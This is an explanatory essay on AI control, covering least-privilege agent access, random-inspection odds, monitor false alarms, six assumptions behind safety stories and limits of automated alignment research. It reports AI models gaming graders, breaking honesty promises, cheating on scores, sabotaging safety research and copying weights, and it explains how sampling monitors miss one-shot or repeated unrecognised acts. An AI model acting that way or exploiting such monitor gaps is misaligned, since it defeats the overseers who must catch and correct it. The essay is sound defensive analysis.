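# AI control and security mindset: getting useful work from AI systems that may be misaligned

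## Working with an AI that might not share your aims

AI control is the attempt to get useful work from an AI system while assuming that the system may be working against the people who run it. In a typical case, an AI company wants an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) to read and write code, run experiments and change files on the company's research computers. The agent does this well in trials, but nobody at the company can tell whether it pursues the aims its developers intended. Under AI control, the company would use the agent without relying on trust, arranging its work so that the outcome is acceptable even if the agent is misaligned.

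A misaligned system is an AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, whether or not it hides them. Its "aims" are whatever its behaviour consistently works towards, which need not involve feelings or a secret plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how the AI laboratory Google DeepMind thinks about these risks, gives an invented example close to the one above. Developers reward a coding system whenever a change it wrote goes into use. The system learns to get changes accepted, which for a long time looks the same as learning to write good code. It takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Satisfied with its record, the developers then give it wider permissions and less supervision, and it uses both to push through a lot of poor code.

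Two things went wrong there. The reward was a flawed measure of what the developers wanted, so the system could score well by doing something else, which Shah and colleagues call specification gaming. The reward also fitted more than one aim, and the system learned one that led to different behaviour from the intended aim only when its circumstances changed, which they call goal misgeneralisation. Both differ from a mistake caused by lack of information, such as an assistant joking about death to a user it doesn't know is at a funeral, because a misaligned system can go wrong even when it has every relevant fact.

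An untrusted AI is a system that is capable enough to do serious harm and has not been shown to be aligned. The label reflects a lack of evidence, so even a well-meaning system can be untrusted. A weak system doesn't count as untrusted, whatever its aims, because it could not do much damage. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues thought that models were still too weak to do serious harm, but they expected that this might change soon.

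In alignment work, developers train an AI system to pursue what they intend. Control takes the system's aims as given and changes its circumstances, such as which files it can reach and who looks at its output. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor with dual controls, who trusts the student but stays ready to brake. The comparison slightly understates the risk, because a learner driver does not want to crash and does not wait for the instructor to look away. A control scheme, meaning the whole set of limits, checks and responses placed around one AI system's work, has to hold up against a system that might intend harm and wait until no one is watching.

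Confinement is an older and simpler idea, which is to cut the system off. Running it on an isolated computer with no network and a narrow channel for answers limits what a misaligned system can do, but also removes most of the reason for having it. That loss may be acceptable for a program that only answers questions. The agent in the example would lose nearly all its value, since it has to run code on real machines to be useful. In practice, confinement is partly a matter of degree. Shah and Flynn include sandboxing, which means running a program in a walled-off part of a computer, among the ordinary safeguards that underlie their own plan.

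An AI company also has to protect against outsiders who would steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or use the model to commit crimes. Shah and colleagues treat these dangers separately from misalignment because the adversary is a person rather than the AI. Even if the company vetted every user and kept the weights secure, an agent could still spoil an experiment that one of the company's own researchers had asked it to run. Misalignment is more like an insider threat, the danger from someone who already has legitimate access. The two problems can also overlap, since a misaligned system might enlist a criminal to help it copy its own weights.

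### What good test results leave open

Testing the agent thoroughly before it gets access to the research computers may not be enough, because some models can now tell a test from real use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records. Such a model may conceal its misalignment or understate its abilities during the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes such behaviour, along with other abilities that undermine control, as "a major challenge to safety testing in practice".

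Testing would have another problem even if models never recognised tests. Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. This process could produce a model that does what its developers intend, or one that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two behave identically wherever the grader rewards what the developers intend, so more tests of that kind will not distinguish them.

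*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, measured this by changing the model's belief and checking whether its behaviour changed too. To change the belief, they trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbook pages, all written as though some fact about the grader were true. Stating the fact in the model's instructions would not have worked, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise the set-up as a test.

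One planted belief is still ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code might conclude that users like them too, and switch in order to please the users. So the researchers planted two beliefs in conflict. In one copy of the model, the grader $G$ prefers some feature $f$ while another party $D$ (users, say, or OpenAI's leadership) prefers its opposite, written $\neg f$. In a second copy the preferences are the other way round. With $R$ for the share of outputs that show the feature, the measure is

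$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A model that ignores both parties shows the feature equally often in both copies, so its gap is 0. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, and one that always follows the other party has a gap of −1.

They applied this to four saved stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run was aimed at capability and included no safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the accompanying paper, reports 36 retrained copies for each stage and 14 sets of coding tasks. The first features were style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early stages to the late ones. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, so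 it is unlikely that later stages had merely become more responsive to authority of any kind.

Because quotation marks are harmless, the team next tested honesty. In the new task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, then finds that it cannot finish its work without it. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty while leadership wants the task finished. Between an early and a late stage of training, the rate of broken promises rose from 40% to 87% in the first copy and fell from 24% to 9% in the second. The pattern was the same in a second task, in which the model is pressured to falsify regulatory reports.

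The 87% is close to the rate at which the late-stage model broke its promise before it had read any invented documents, so believing that the grader wants results did little to make it less honest. The model's behaviour changed when it believed instead that the grader was marking honesty, and it then mostly kept its word. A safety test that a model recognises as a test of honesty could have much the same effect.

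Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew. It mostly identified the party each model had learned to please, though a model trained to please users came out as slightly favouring the grader on three of four task sets. The measured gap also rose for two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests, from 33 to 86 percentage points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other. However, the trend comes from a single training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and on some of those tasks the rise was small or uncertain. The measure also cannot distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, a difference that matters a good deal for how dangerous the model is. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as aiming for a high score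 on its current task, which is a narrower aim than a long-term scheme against its developers.

The study does not show that any model now in use is plotting. If anything, evidence from daily use suggests otherwise. Shah and Flynn report that Google DeepMind's prototype monitor has reviewed a million coding tasks, and that most of the events it flagged came from misunderstanding or overeagerness. But the case for control rests on a weaker claim, that ordinary training can produce a system whose good conduct depends on what it expects to be graded, and that ordinary tests might not reveal this. The study is good evidence for that claim. It also gives a reason to doubt that developers can train the fault away, because a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full marks, leaving nothing for training to penalise.

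### Two lines of defence

If neither training nor testing can establish what a system is aiming at, a developer needs a fallback. In 2025, Shah and colleagues described two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is the model itself. Developers try to judge its outputs well, using AI systems to help human judges find flaws they would otherwise miss. They then train the model on those judgements and look for unfamiliar situations in which it still behaves badly. The second line, which they and others call AI control, is the system around the model. It includes monitoring and limits on access, and it should prevent severe harm even if the first line has failed. The approach owes its present form largely to Redwood Research, a non-profit. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, both of Redwood, are named in the acknowledgements of Google DeepMind's 2026 plan.

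The two lines call for different evidence. To know that the first has held, developers would have to know the model's real aims. They can test the second without knowing them. Staff playing the attacker instruct or train the model to attempt some harmless substitute for real damage, then see how far it gets. This replaces a hard question about the model's motives with an easier one about what would happen if they were bad. The answer is only as good as the staged attempt, because a real adversary might try harder or think of something else.

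The two lines of defence are also not fully independent. If a monitor catches the agent misbehaving, the natural response is to train the agent not to do it again, but Shah and colleagues caution that this could teach it to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. Using the second line to repair the first may therefore weaken both.

Google DeepMind's fuller plan, published in June 2026, still treats alignment as the primary defence and control as an added layer. In *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents* (Kahn, 2026), Rohin Shah, who leads the company's alignment work, gives the question behind the plan: if alignment fails, "how can we mitigate harm anyway?" Kahn reports that the company concedes in the plan that the alignment problem may never be fully solved. The company assumes that a powerful agent could be misaligned and could try to evade oversight,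 but as a basis for security planning rather than a forecast (Axios, *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*, 2026).

The 2025 approach addresses systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, but it leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes control as a field that "remains nascent".

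### Why developers do not wait for proof

One reason for the company to let its agent use the research computers before anyone has proved it aligned is that no such proof is in sight, and nobody can say how long the company would have to wait for one. Developers could argue that they rewarded the right things in training, but they cannot show that training covered every situation the system will meet. They could also try to understand the finished model well enough to certify it, but Shah and colleagues regard that as far off.

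When one company holds back, its competitors carry on. Shah and colleagues observe that if one incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others may accomplish very little. The commercial pressure is considerable, and the Singapore contributors put the growth in revenue from the most advanced models at more than 400% in a year. The race is a convincing explanation of what companies do but a weaker justification for it, since every company that cites the race is also taking part in it, and citing it does not make an untrusted agent safer to use.

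The value of the work is another reason to use untrusted AI. Shah and Flynn cite an estimate that AI agents could create $2.9 trillion of economic value in the United States alone by 2030, and Shah and colleagues hold that deciding to forgo benefits on that scale would require significant evidence. Both works come from a company that builds and sells these systems, so the reader may want to discount the figure. Even if it is far too high, refusing all use of untrusted AI also does harm, partly to people who would have gained from better medicine or faster science.

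The last reason, and the one most particular to this field, is that AI labour may help to solve alignment itself. If AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems, people will have little time to notice and deal with new problems, and Shah and colleagues expect that AI may have to take on more of the safety work as a result. They describe OpenAI's strategy as focused on automating alignment research, whereas they see automation as a way to speed up the research rather than as the main goal. Developers already use AI to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

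The hope is awkwardly circular. Developers want help with alignment because they cannot yet tell whether their systems are aligned, and the help would come from those same systems. An agent with access to research computers may well be running the experiments meant to show whether agents like it should be trusted with that access. If it quietly degraded safety research, it would damage the work meant to expose it. Google DeepMind's plan lists this kind of sabotage among the threats it has to address.

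## How a control scheme limits the AI, and what it takes for granted

Employers have long relied on people who might be dishonest, and many have managed the risk by limiting what any one person can do alone. A bank teller can open one cash drawer but not the vault. A colleague counts the drawer at the end of the day, a large transfer needs a second signature, and the bank can freeze an account or reverse a payment if something looks wrong. A control scheme applies the same kinds of safeguards to an AI: narrow access, division of duties, a second signature, review of work, records, and the power to stop and undo actions.

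Computer security adopted several of these limits decades before AI agents existed. Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and Levchenko was still teaching from their original pages in *Principles* (2017), a university lecture on computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the principles because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. They meant them as warnings that a design needs a careful second look, rather than as absolute rules. Shah and colleagues draw on this tradition when they treat the AI as an untrusted insider.

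### Safeguards that institutions already use

Narrow access follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, which gives every user and program only the permissions the job requires, to limit the damage from an accident or error. Armies similarly share secrets on a need-to-know basis. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency, applies least privilege to people and to software acting on their behalf, and an AI agent fits that description.

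The default level of access also matters. Saltzer and Schroeder advised starting from no access and adding what someone can justify, instead of starting from full access and listing what to forbid. In a large system, somebody will forget to set a permission. If the default is to deny access, a user who needs it soon complains, but if the default is to allow it, nobody notices. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the everyday example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to come in and staff may use only in an emergency.

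The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives a hypothetical example of an AI agent with too much access. A company lets the agent handle purchasing. To reduce friction, the company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and through it gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. A misaligned agent with the same permissions could make the same changes and payments without an outside attacker.

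Division of duties means splitting a job so that no one person can both commit a fraud and hide it. In many firms, the person who approves payments does not keep the books. NIST wants one group of staff to administer access to a system and another to administer its audits. By the same reasoning, an agent that writes code should not decide whether the code goes into use or be able to change its own permissions. NIST describes the benefit as protection against wrongdoing "without collusion", so the safeguard weakens if the two parties cooperate. Giving both jobs to copies of the same model may therefore add little protection.

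An institution can require two people to approve its most dangerous actions beforehand, so that one deception or breach of trust is not enough to set them off. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples were the bank safe-deposit box that needs two keys and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people each give the correct command. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, but warns that waiting for a second person can be dangerous in an emergency.

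An agent with permission to edit an experiment can still edit it badly, so someone has to check the work itself. In a control scheme, the checker is a person or a separate AI. Records let the checker later reconstruct what happened, and NIST recommends logging every use of a powerful function as one way to detect misuse by insiders. If the checker finds something wrong, the company needs to be able to interrupt the agent and undo its changes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping earlier versions of a system for this reason.

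### One request from start to finish

Suppose a researcher at the AI company asks the agent to fix a bug in the program that scores an honesty test, rerun the test on the company's newest model, and delete old results to make room.

Before the agent starts, the scheme issues it a key that expires when the job ends. The key gives access to a copy of the scoring program, the test questions and a fixed amount of computing time. The agent can run the new model but cannot copy its weights, open other teams' files or write to the log that records its commands. Nobody had to anticipate and forbid each of these actions, because the key gives access only to what the job needs.

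The agent finds the bug, rewrites forty lines and asks to put its version into use. A checker compares the change with the original request and looks for anything the researcher did not ask for. If it finds nothing, the test can run without human approval, since it is easy to rerun and the old program is still available.

The company might never recover deleted results, so the scheme holds that part of the request until a person approves it. The company decides in advance which acts need approval, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre says explicitly that the agent should not make this decision. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that requires human judgement before access, partly to discourage abuse. It would take less effort to move the old results into storage for a month before deleting them, so that a mistake or sabotage could be reversed during that time.

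Suppose the checker finds that the new code leaves out every question the model declined to answer. That might be a sensible correction, or it might make an evasive model look honest, so the checker raises an alarm. The agent's key stops working, its change doesn't take effect, and a staff member reads the code, the log and the researcher's request.

If the researcher confirms that declined questions should not count, the job resumes and the company has lost perhaps an hour. If not, the company discards the change. One bad change makes it more likely that earlier bad changes went unnoticed, so someone should review the agent's previous work on scoring programs. Other agents running on the same model may have the same fault, and the company may want to restrict their access until it finds out.

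### How much random inspection catches

Careful human review is slow, so a company might inspect only a random sample of what its agents do. Let $p$ be the share of acts it inspects, and assume for now that an inspector always recognises a bad act. If the agent commits $n$ bad acts, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With 2% of acts inspected, the chances are as follows.

| Bad acts | Chance of catching at least one |
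|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

If a company inspects a random 2% of an AI agent's actions, it will probably catch an agent that slightly spoils one experiment after another, just as it would probably catch an employee who pads every expense claim. It probably won't catch an agent that copies the company's model weights to an outside computer, because that agent needs to succeed only once, and the act has a 98% chance of going uninspected. To have a 95% chance of catching that one act, the company would have to inspect 95% of all actions. It would do better to require a second person's approval for the few acts that could do such harm.

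Even when misconduct is repeated, an average of 49 bad acts go through before inspection catches the first one, so the method makes sense only where the company could tolerate 49 of them. A low rate of inspection may still deter a human employee, who has a job and a reputation to lose. Nobody knows what a misaligned system would count as a loss, so a company cannot rely on deterrence in the same way.

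The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every bad act they see. If they recognise only half, the effective rate drops to 1%, and the chance of catching at least one bad act in a hundred drops from 87% to 63%. The 63% figure still assumes that each miss is independent of the others. If the agent instead repeats a single trick, and there is a 50% chance that inspectors cannot recognise that trick, the chance of catching it within a hundred attempts is about 43%, and it never rises above 50% however long the agent continues.

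The choice of acts to inspect also has to be unpredictable. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, open design, is that a protection should not depend on keeping its design secret, only on a secret that is easier to guard. The agent can know that the company inspects 2% of its acts, as long as it cannot tell which 2%.

### Who reads the alarms

A separate AI can read everything the agent does, so the check doesn't depend on a sample. However, it will sometimes flag harmless work, and at scale, reviewing these false alarms takes a lot of time. If agents complete 10,000 tasks a month and the checker wrongly flags 1% of them, somebody has to review 100 false alarms. At half an hour each, that is 50 hours of skilled work a month.

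The hours spent on review may be a smaller problem than the effect of false alarms on the reviewer. Suppose that one of the 10,000 tasks is harmful, and that the checker flags harmful tasks 80% of the time. There are then about 125 false alarms for every real one, and a reviewer who has dismissed the last hundred alarms has good reason to expect to dismiss the next. The company could make the checker less sensitive, so that it wrongly flags only 0.1% of tasks and raises ten false alarms a month, but it would then miss more of the subtle harm.

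OpenAI's figures show how low the false alarm rate has to be in practice. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reports that the company's checker read tens of millions of runs by internal coding agents in about five months. Around 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts and went to human reviewers, or about 200 a month, which a small team could read. Many of these came from deliberate tests by staff. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the same runs would have produced hundreds of thousands of alerts.

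Such a low number of alerts could mean that the checker is very precise or that it doesn't flag doubtful cases. To tell which, we would need to know how many harmful runs it missed, and the number of alerts doesn't show that.

### What safety costs

Every safeguard takes time and money and makes the AI less useful to the company. If a second signature takes five minutes, requiring one for all 10,000 monthly tasks would take 833 hours, or the full-time work of about five people. Requiring it for only the 100 riskiest would take a little over eight hours. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore recommends sorting an agent's actions by their likely impact and how easy they are to reverse, then matching the safeguard to the action.

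Sorting actions saves a lot of work, but an action put in the wrong category gets the wrong check. In the example above, the change to the scoring program counted as routine because the company could restore the old version at any time. But if nobody had noticed the change, the company might have released a model based on a false test result, which would be much harder to undo.

Controls also cause delays. An agent that finishes its part in two minutes may wait overnight for approval, and the researcher waiting with it will be tempted to ask for broader permissions next time. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it essential that protections be easy to use, so that people would routinely apply them correctly. A somewhat looser rule may well be safer if staff follow it but would work around a stricter one.

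An organisation can always reduce the risk from an AI agent by asking less of it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive and, until standards mature, to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. On that advice, the AI company in the example should not give its agent any access to the research computers. The agencies write for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, many of which can wait. AI developers want agents for the sensitive work that the advice rules out, and they are counting on good enough safeguards to offset the added risk.

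### Six assumptions

Whether that bet is reasonable depends on facts that a diagram of the scheme cannot establish. A company that calls its scheme secure has a safety story, a chain of factual claims that are supposed to imply the scheme is secure. All such stories share six assumptions.

1. The safeguards are switched on. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when staff may be most inclined to suspend the checks. A checker that is off raises no alarms, and from a distance this looks just like an agent that is behaving well.

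2. The access limits hold. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder reported that attempts to break into a large number of general-purpose systems had all succeeded in reaching information that should have been out of reach. Everyday use doesn't reveal such holes, because ordinary users do not go looking for improper routes. Permissions can also go stale. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns about systems that check a permission once, at start-up, and keep relying on the answer after circumstances have changed.

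3. The records are true. A thief who breaks into a flimsy filing cabinet with a strong padlock at least leaves a broken cabinet. Computers seldom show damage of that kind, and Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that a clever attacker can undo stored records of tampering. In another of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's invented cases, an agent that installs software updates has permission to write almost anywhere. A dishonest employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs while it is there, and it does both. Keeping logs where agents cannot write to them prevents this, as long as the second assumption is sound.

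4. The checkers are competent and independent. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as an AI's abilities pull ahead of its overseer's, although they also expect monitoring to benefit as AI improves. Measuring competence is difficult even now. AI News reports that OpenAI's checker consistently did better than employees at flagging problems. A reader of OpenAI's own account, *How we monitor internal coding agents*, replied that employee reports are a low bar, and asked how the checker performs against attacks designed to evade it. Independence is a separate matter, since two excellent checkers with the same blind spot are little better than one.

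5. People act on alarms. Somebody has to be on duty, understand what the alarm means, and have the authority to halt work that colleagues are waiting for. If the previous hundred alarms were false and a deadline is close, that person also needs to be willing to do it.

6. The company can stop the harm in time. Agents can work faster than people can monitor them, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes. OpenAI's checker reviewed sessions only after they had ended, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), and AI News describes blocking actions before they happen as a long-term aim. Reviewing afterwards is good enough for a faulty piece of code that nobody has used yet. It does nothing about model weights that have already left the building.

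## The work that control is meant to make safe to use

Limits, reviews and delays are worthwhile only if the company gets useful work from the AI and can tell that it is useful. A control scheme could work exactly as planned, and the company could still end up with a report whose quality nobody can judge. The benefit of control therefore depends a good deal on the kind of work the AI is doing.

Some results are easy to check, whoever produced them. In a machine-checked proof, a program confirms that each step follows from the ones before. A proof from an untrusted AI is then as good as one from a famous mathematician, as long as people have read the theorem statement and agree that it is the one they wanted. Similarly, when the agent hands over a retrained model, the company can measure its score on a test that the agent has not seen.

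Other results need judgement, because it may take a year to find out whether a research plan was any good, and a safety argument may face no real test until the disaster it ruled out happens. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives two examples from AI safety: forecasting the risks of systems that do not exist yet, and detecting deception in a model, which depends on working out what the model believes and intends.

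Many jobs combine work that can be checked by running a program with work that requires judgement. When the agent in the earlier example repairs the program that scores an honesty test, anyone can run the new version and see that the bug is gone. But someone still has to judge whether declining to answer a question should count against a model's honesty, because running the program can't settle that.

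### The plan to automate alignment research

Many safety researchers most want controlled AI to do alignment research, because people alone might not finish it in time. Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that making superintelligence safe could take a huge amount of difficult work, and that human researchers are slow and few. In a talk on automating alignment, Carlsmith grants that a little human labour might solve the problem, but does not want to rely on that. If the problem needs a lot of labour and people have to supply all of it, developers would have to hold back the most capable AI considerably.

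Carlsmith's goal is an AI that does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He calls it an "alignment MVP" (for "minimum viable product"). A developer with such a system could do alignment research at least as well as human researchers alone, and much faster.

To get useful alignment research from AIs, people have to be able to tell good research from bad. Carlsmith proposes to begin with empirical research, in which AI agents run experiments, and to put much of that labour into better ways of evaluating AI work. Evaluators can examine the work itself, for instance by having other AIs help a human reviewer, or the process behind it, such as how a model's training carries over to new situations. Carlsmith brings in scheming, the possibility that the AI is hiding its aims and working against its developers, only after this discussion. The order makes sense because people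 would have to evaluate even a perfectly honest AI's research.

### Problems with a score to aim at

AI agents already do well on problems that come with a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which resembles the position of people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A score of 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined research, at a cost of about $18,000.

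*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this to ten faults that public tests already measure, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken opinion). For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, trying to correct it in a small open model. An agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, choose a method, write a short paper describing it, and train the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the outcome. The agent had to finish the paper before any result was available, so it could not adjust its explanation to fit.

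For each test $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

Each fault had three to five such tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares. A method that scored 0.8 on two tests and 0 on a third would have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not score well by neglecting one test. The scoring program automatically disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

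For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved on the original model in a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, the chosen methods helped with almost every fault.

The team also collected 30 ideas covering seven of the faults from 28 human researchers. The researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. Anthropic reports in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

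The comparison favoured the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and take the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods at a scale people cannot match, and people then refine the most promising ones. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid its researchers $150 an hour, so the arrangement could be worthwhile even if the agents' average idea were poor.

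Of the 1,601 methods the agents produced, 39 involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. This is somewhat reassuring, but the team notes that its agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a misaligned agent might try harder.

The team also ran an early trial closer to what AI companies need, in which a weaker model helps align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. The score covers only the same ten faults.

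### Choosing the next experiment

In these studies, coding skill and persistence contributed to the agents' success, so it is hard to say how well they chose their experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure that choice alone in *TasteVal*. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent, the same one in every run, carries it out. The model then interprets the results and designs the next experiment. There are eight tasks, and each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip. For comparison, 24 human experts, at least two per task, used the same coding agent and designed their experiments without AI help. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

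They compare how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

$$M = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needs}}{\text{computing time the model needs}}$$

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an $M$ of 2.3, so it needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Since December 2025, $M$ has doubled about every three months for the leading models. The quality of their final results, ignoring computing time, has doubled about every 14.6 months, and that rate has not accelerated.

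Designing experiments for TasteVal takes judgement, but the work still counts as checkable for the purposes of control because people don't need judgement to evaluate the results. A bad hunch wastes some computing time and then shows up in the score. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, and they point out that this choice may overstate AI's progress in research generally.

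### Judging proposals without a score

Models have done much worse at judging research that has no score. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, rated the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The team kept pairs of proposals that a researcher had rated at least two points apart with strong confidence, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and for each one a model has to pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

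The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experienced researchers. Guessing would give 50%, so the model's advantage over guessing was a little over a third of the researchers'. With so few pairs, each model's figure could be off by about ten points in either direction. The other leading models' scores were all consistent with guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although Baig and colleagues note that both ranked with the best models on general tests of AI agents.

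Some of the weakness may be fairly superficial. Reversing the order of the same two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even when told not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. It is less clear whether training on such a test would improve judgement in general. In a LessWrong discussion, one of the benchmark's authors doubts that skill on one hard-to-verify test carries over easily to others, since models would probably be much stronger by now if it did.

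The human figure of 77% applies only to the cases where at least one of the researchers was most certain. Before discussion and filtering, they agreed with each other just 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experienced researchers, who may be wrong. A company may therefore have no dependable human standard for checking an AI's research plans.

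Two other comparisons from November 2026 don't rely on the same small panel, and both suggest that AI still has trouble with open-ended work. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This standard is also imperfect, because a proposal that resembles nothing in print could still be a good one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a trial of six models on the organisation's own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability.

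### Convincing work that is wrong

The main objection to automating alignment research applies even if the AI has no bad aims. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers could come to believe a badly misaligned AI is safe even if no AI had tried to sabotage their work. The research is supposed to lead to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation of AI is safe. Much of the work behind that assessment is hard to supervise, so it will contain systematic errors that nobody notices. Human research has this problem too, but automation could produce far more research than people can examine closely.

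Combining the evidence is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues point out that different studies often share assumptions and methods. AI agents may share weights and training data, and human researchers share biases. Treating the studies' findings as independent can lead to a far too confident assessment, even if every finding is correct.

Suppose a company runs five studies of a model, each with a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. But if there is a 5% chance that all five rely on the same false assumption and that it hides the flaw, the chance that they all miss it is at least 1 in 20. Fifty more studies that rely on the same assumption would not bring that chance below 1 in 20.

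Training could also make the errors more persuasive. If people reward an AI for research they find convincing, training will discourage only the mistakes they notice. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but often misjudges what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression of one model, but it fits what Højmark and colleagues measured in o3, whose behaviour depended more on the grader's supposed wishes as training went on.

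The volume of output adds to the problem. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes three cases from the organisation Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes in dense jargon. Researchers who read the logs often misunderstood what had happened. Even a score did not always help, because agents would optimise for it and miss the point of the task.

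Limits on access may stop an agent from copying model weights or deleting results, but they cannot prevent a mistake in a safety report that the company asked the agent to write. The mistake does harm when people believe the report, and the company may already have trained and released the next model by the time anyone finds it. Review is the safeguard that applies here, but it works only if the reviewer can recognise the error. A misaligned agent could also introduce such an error on purpose, and the company might never learn whether it was deliberate.

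### What narrow tasks can buy

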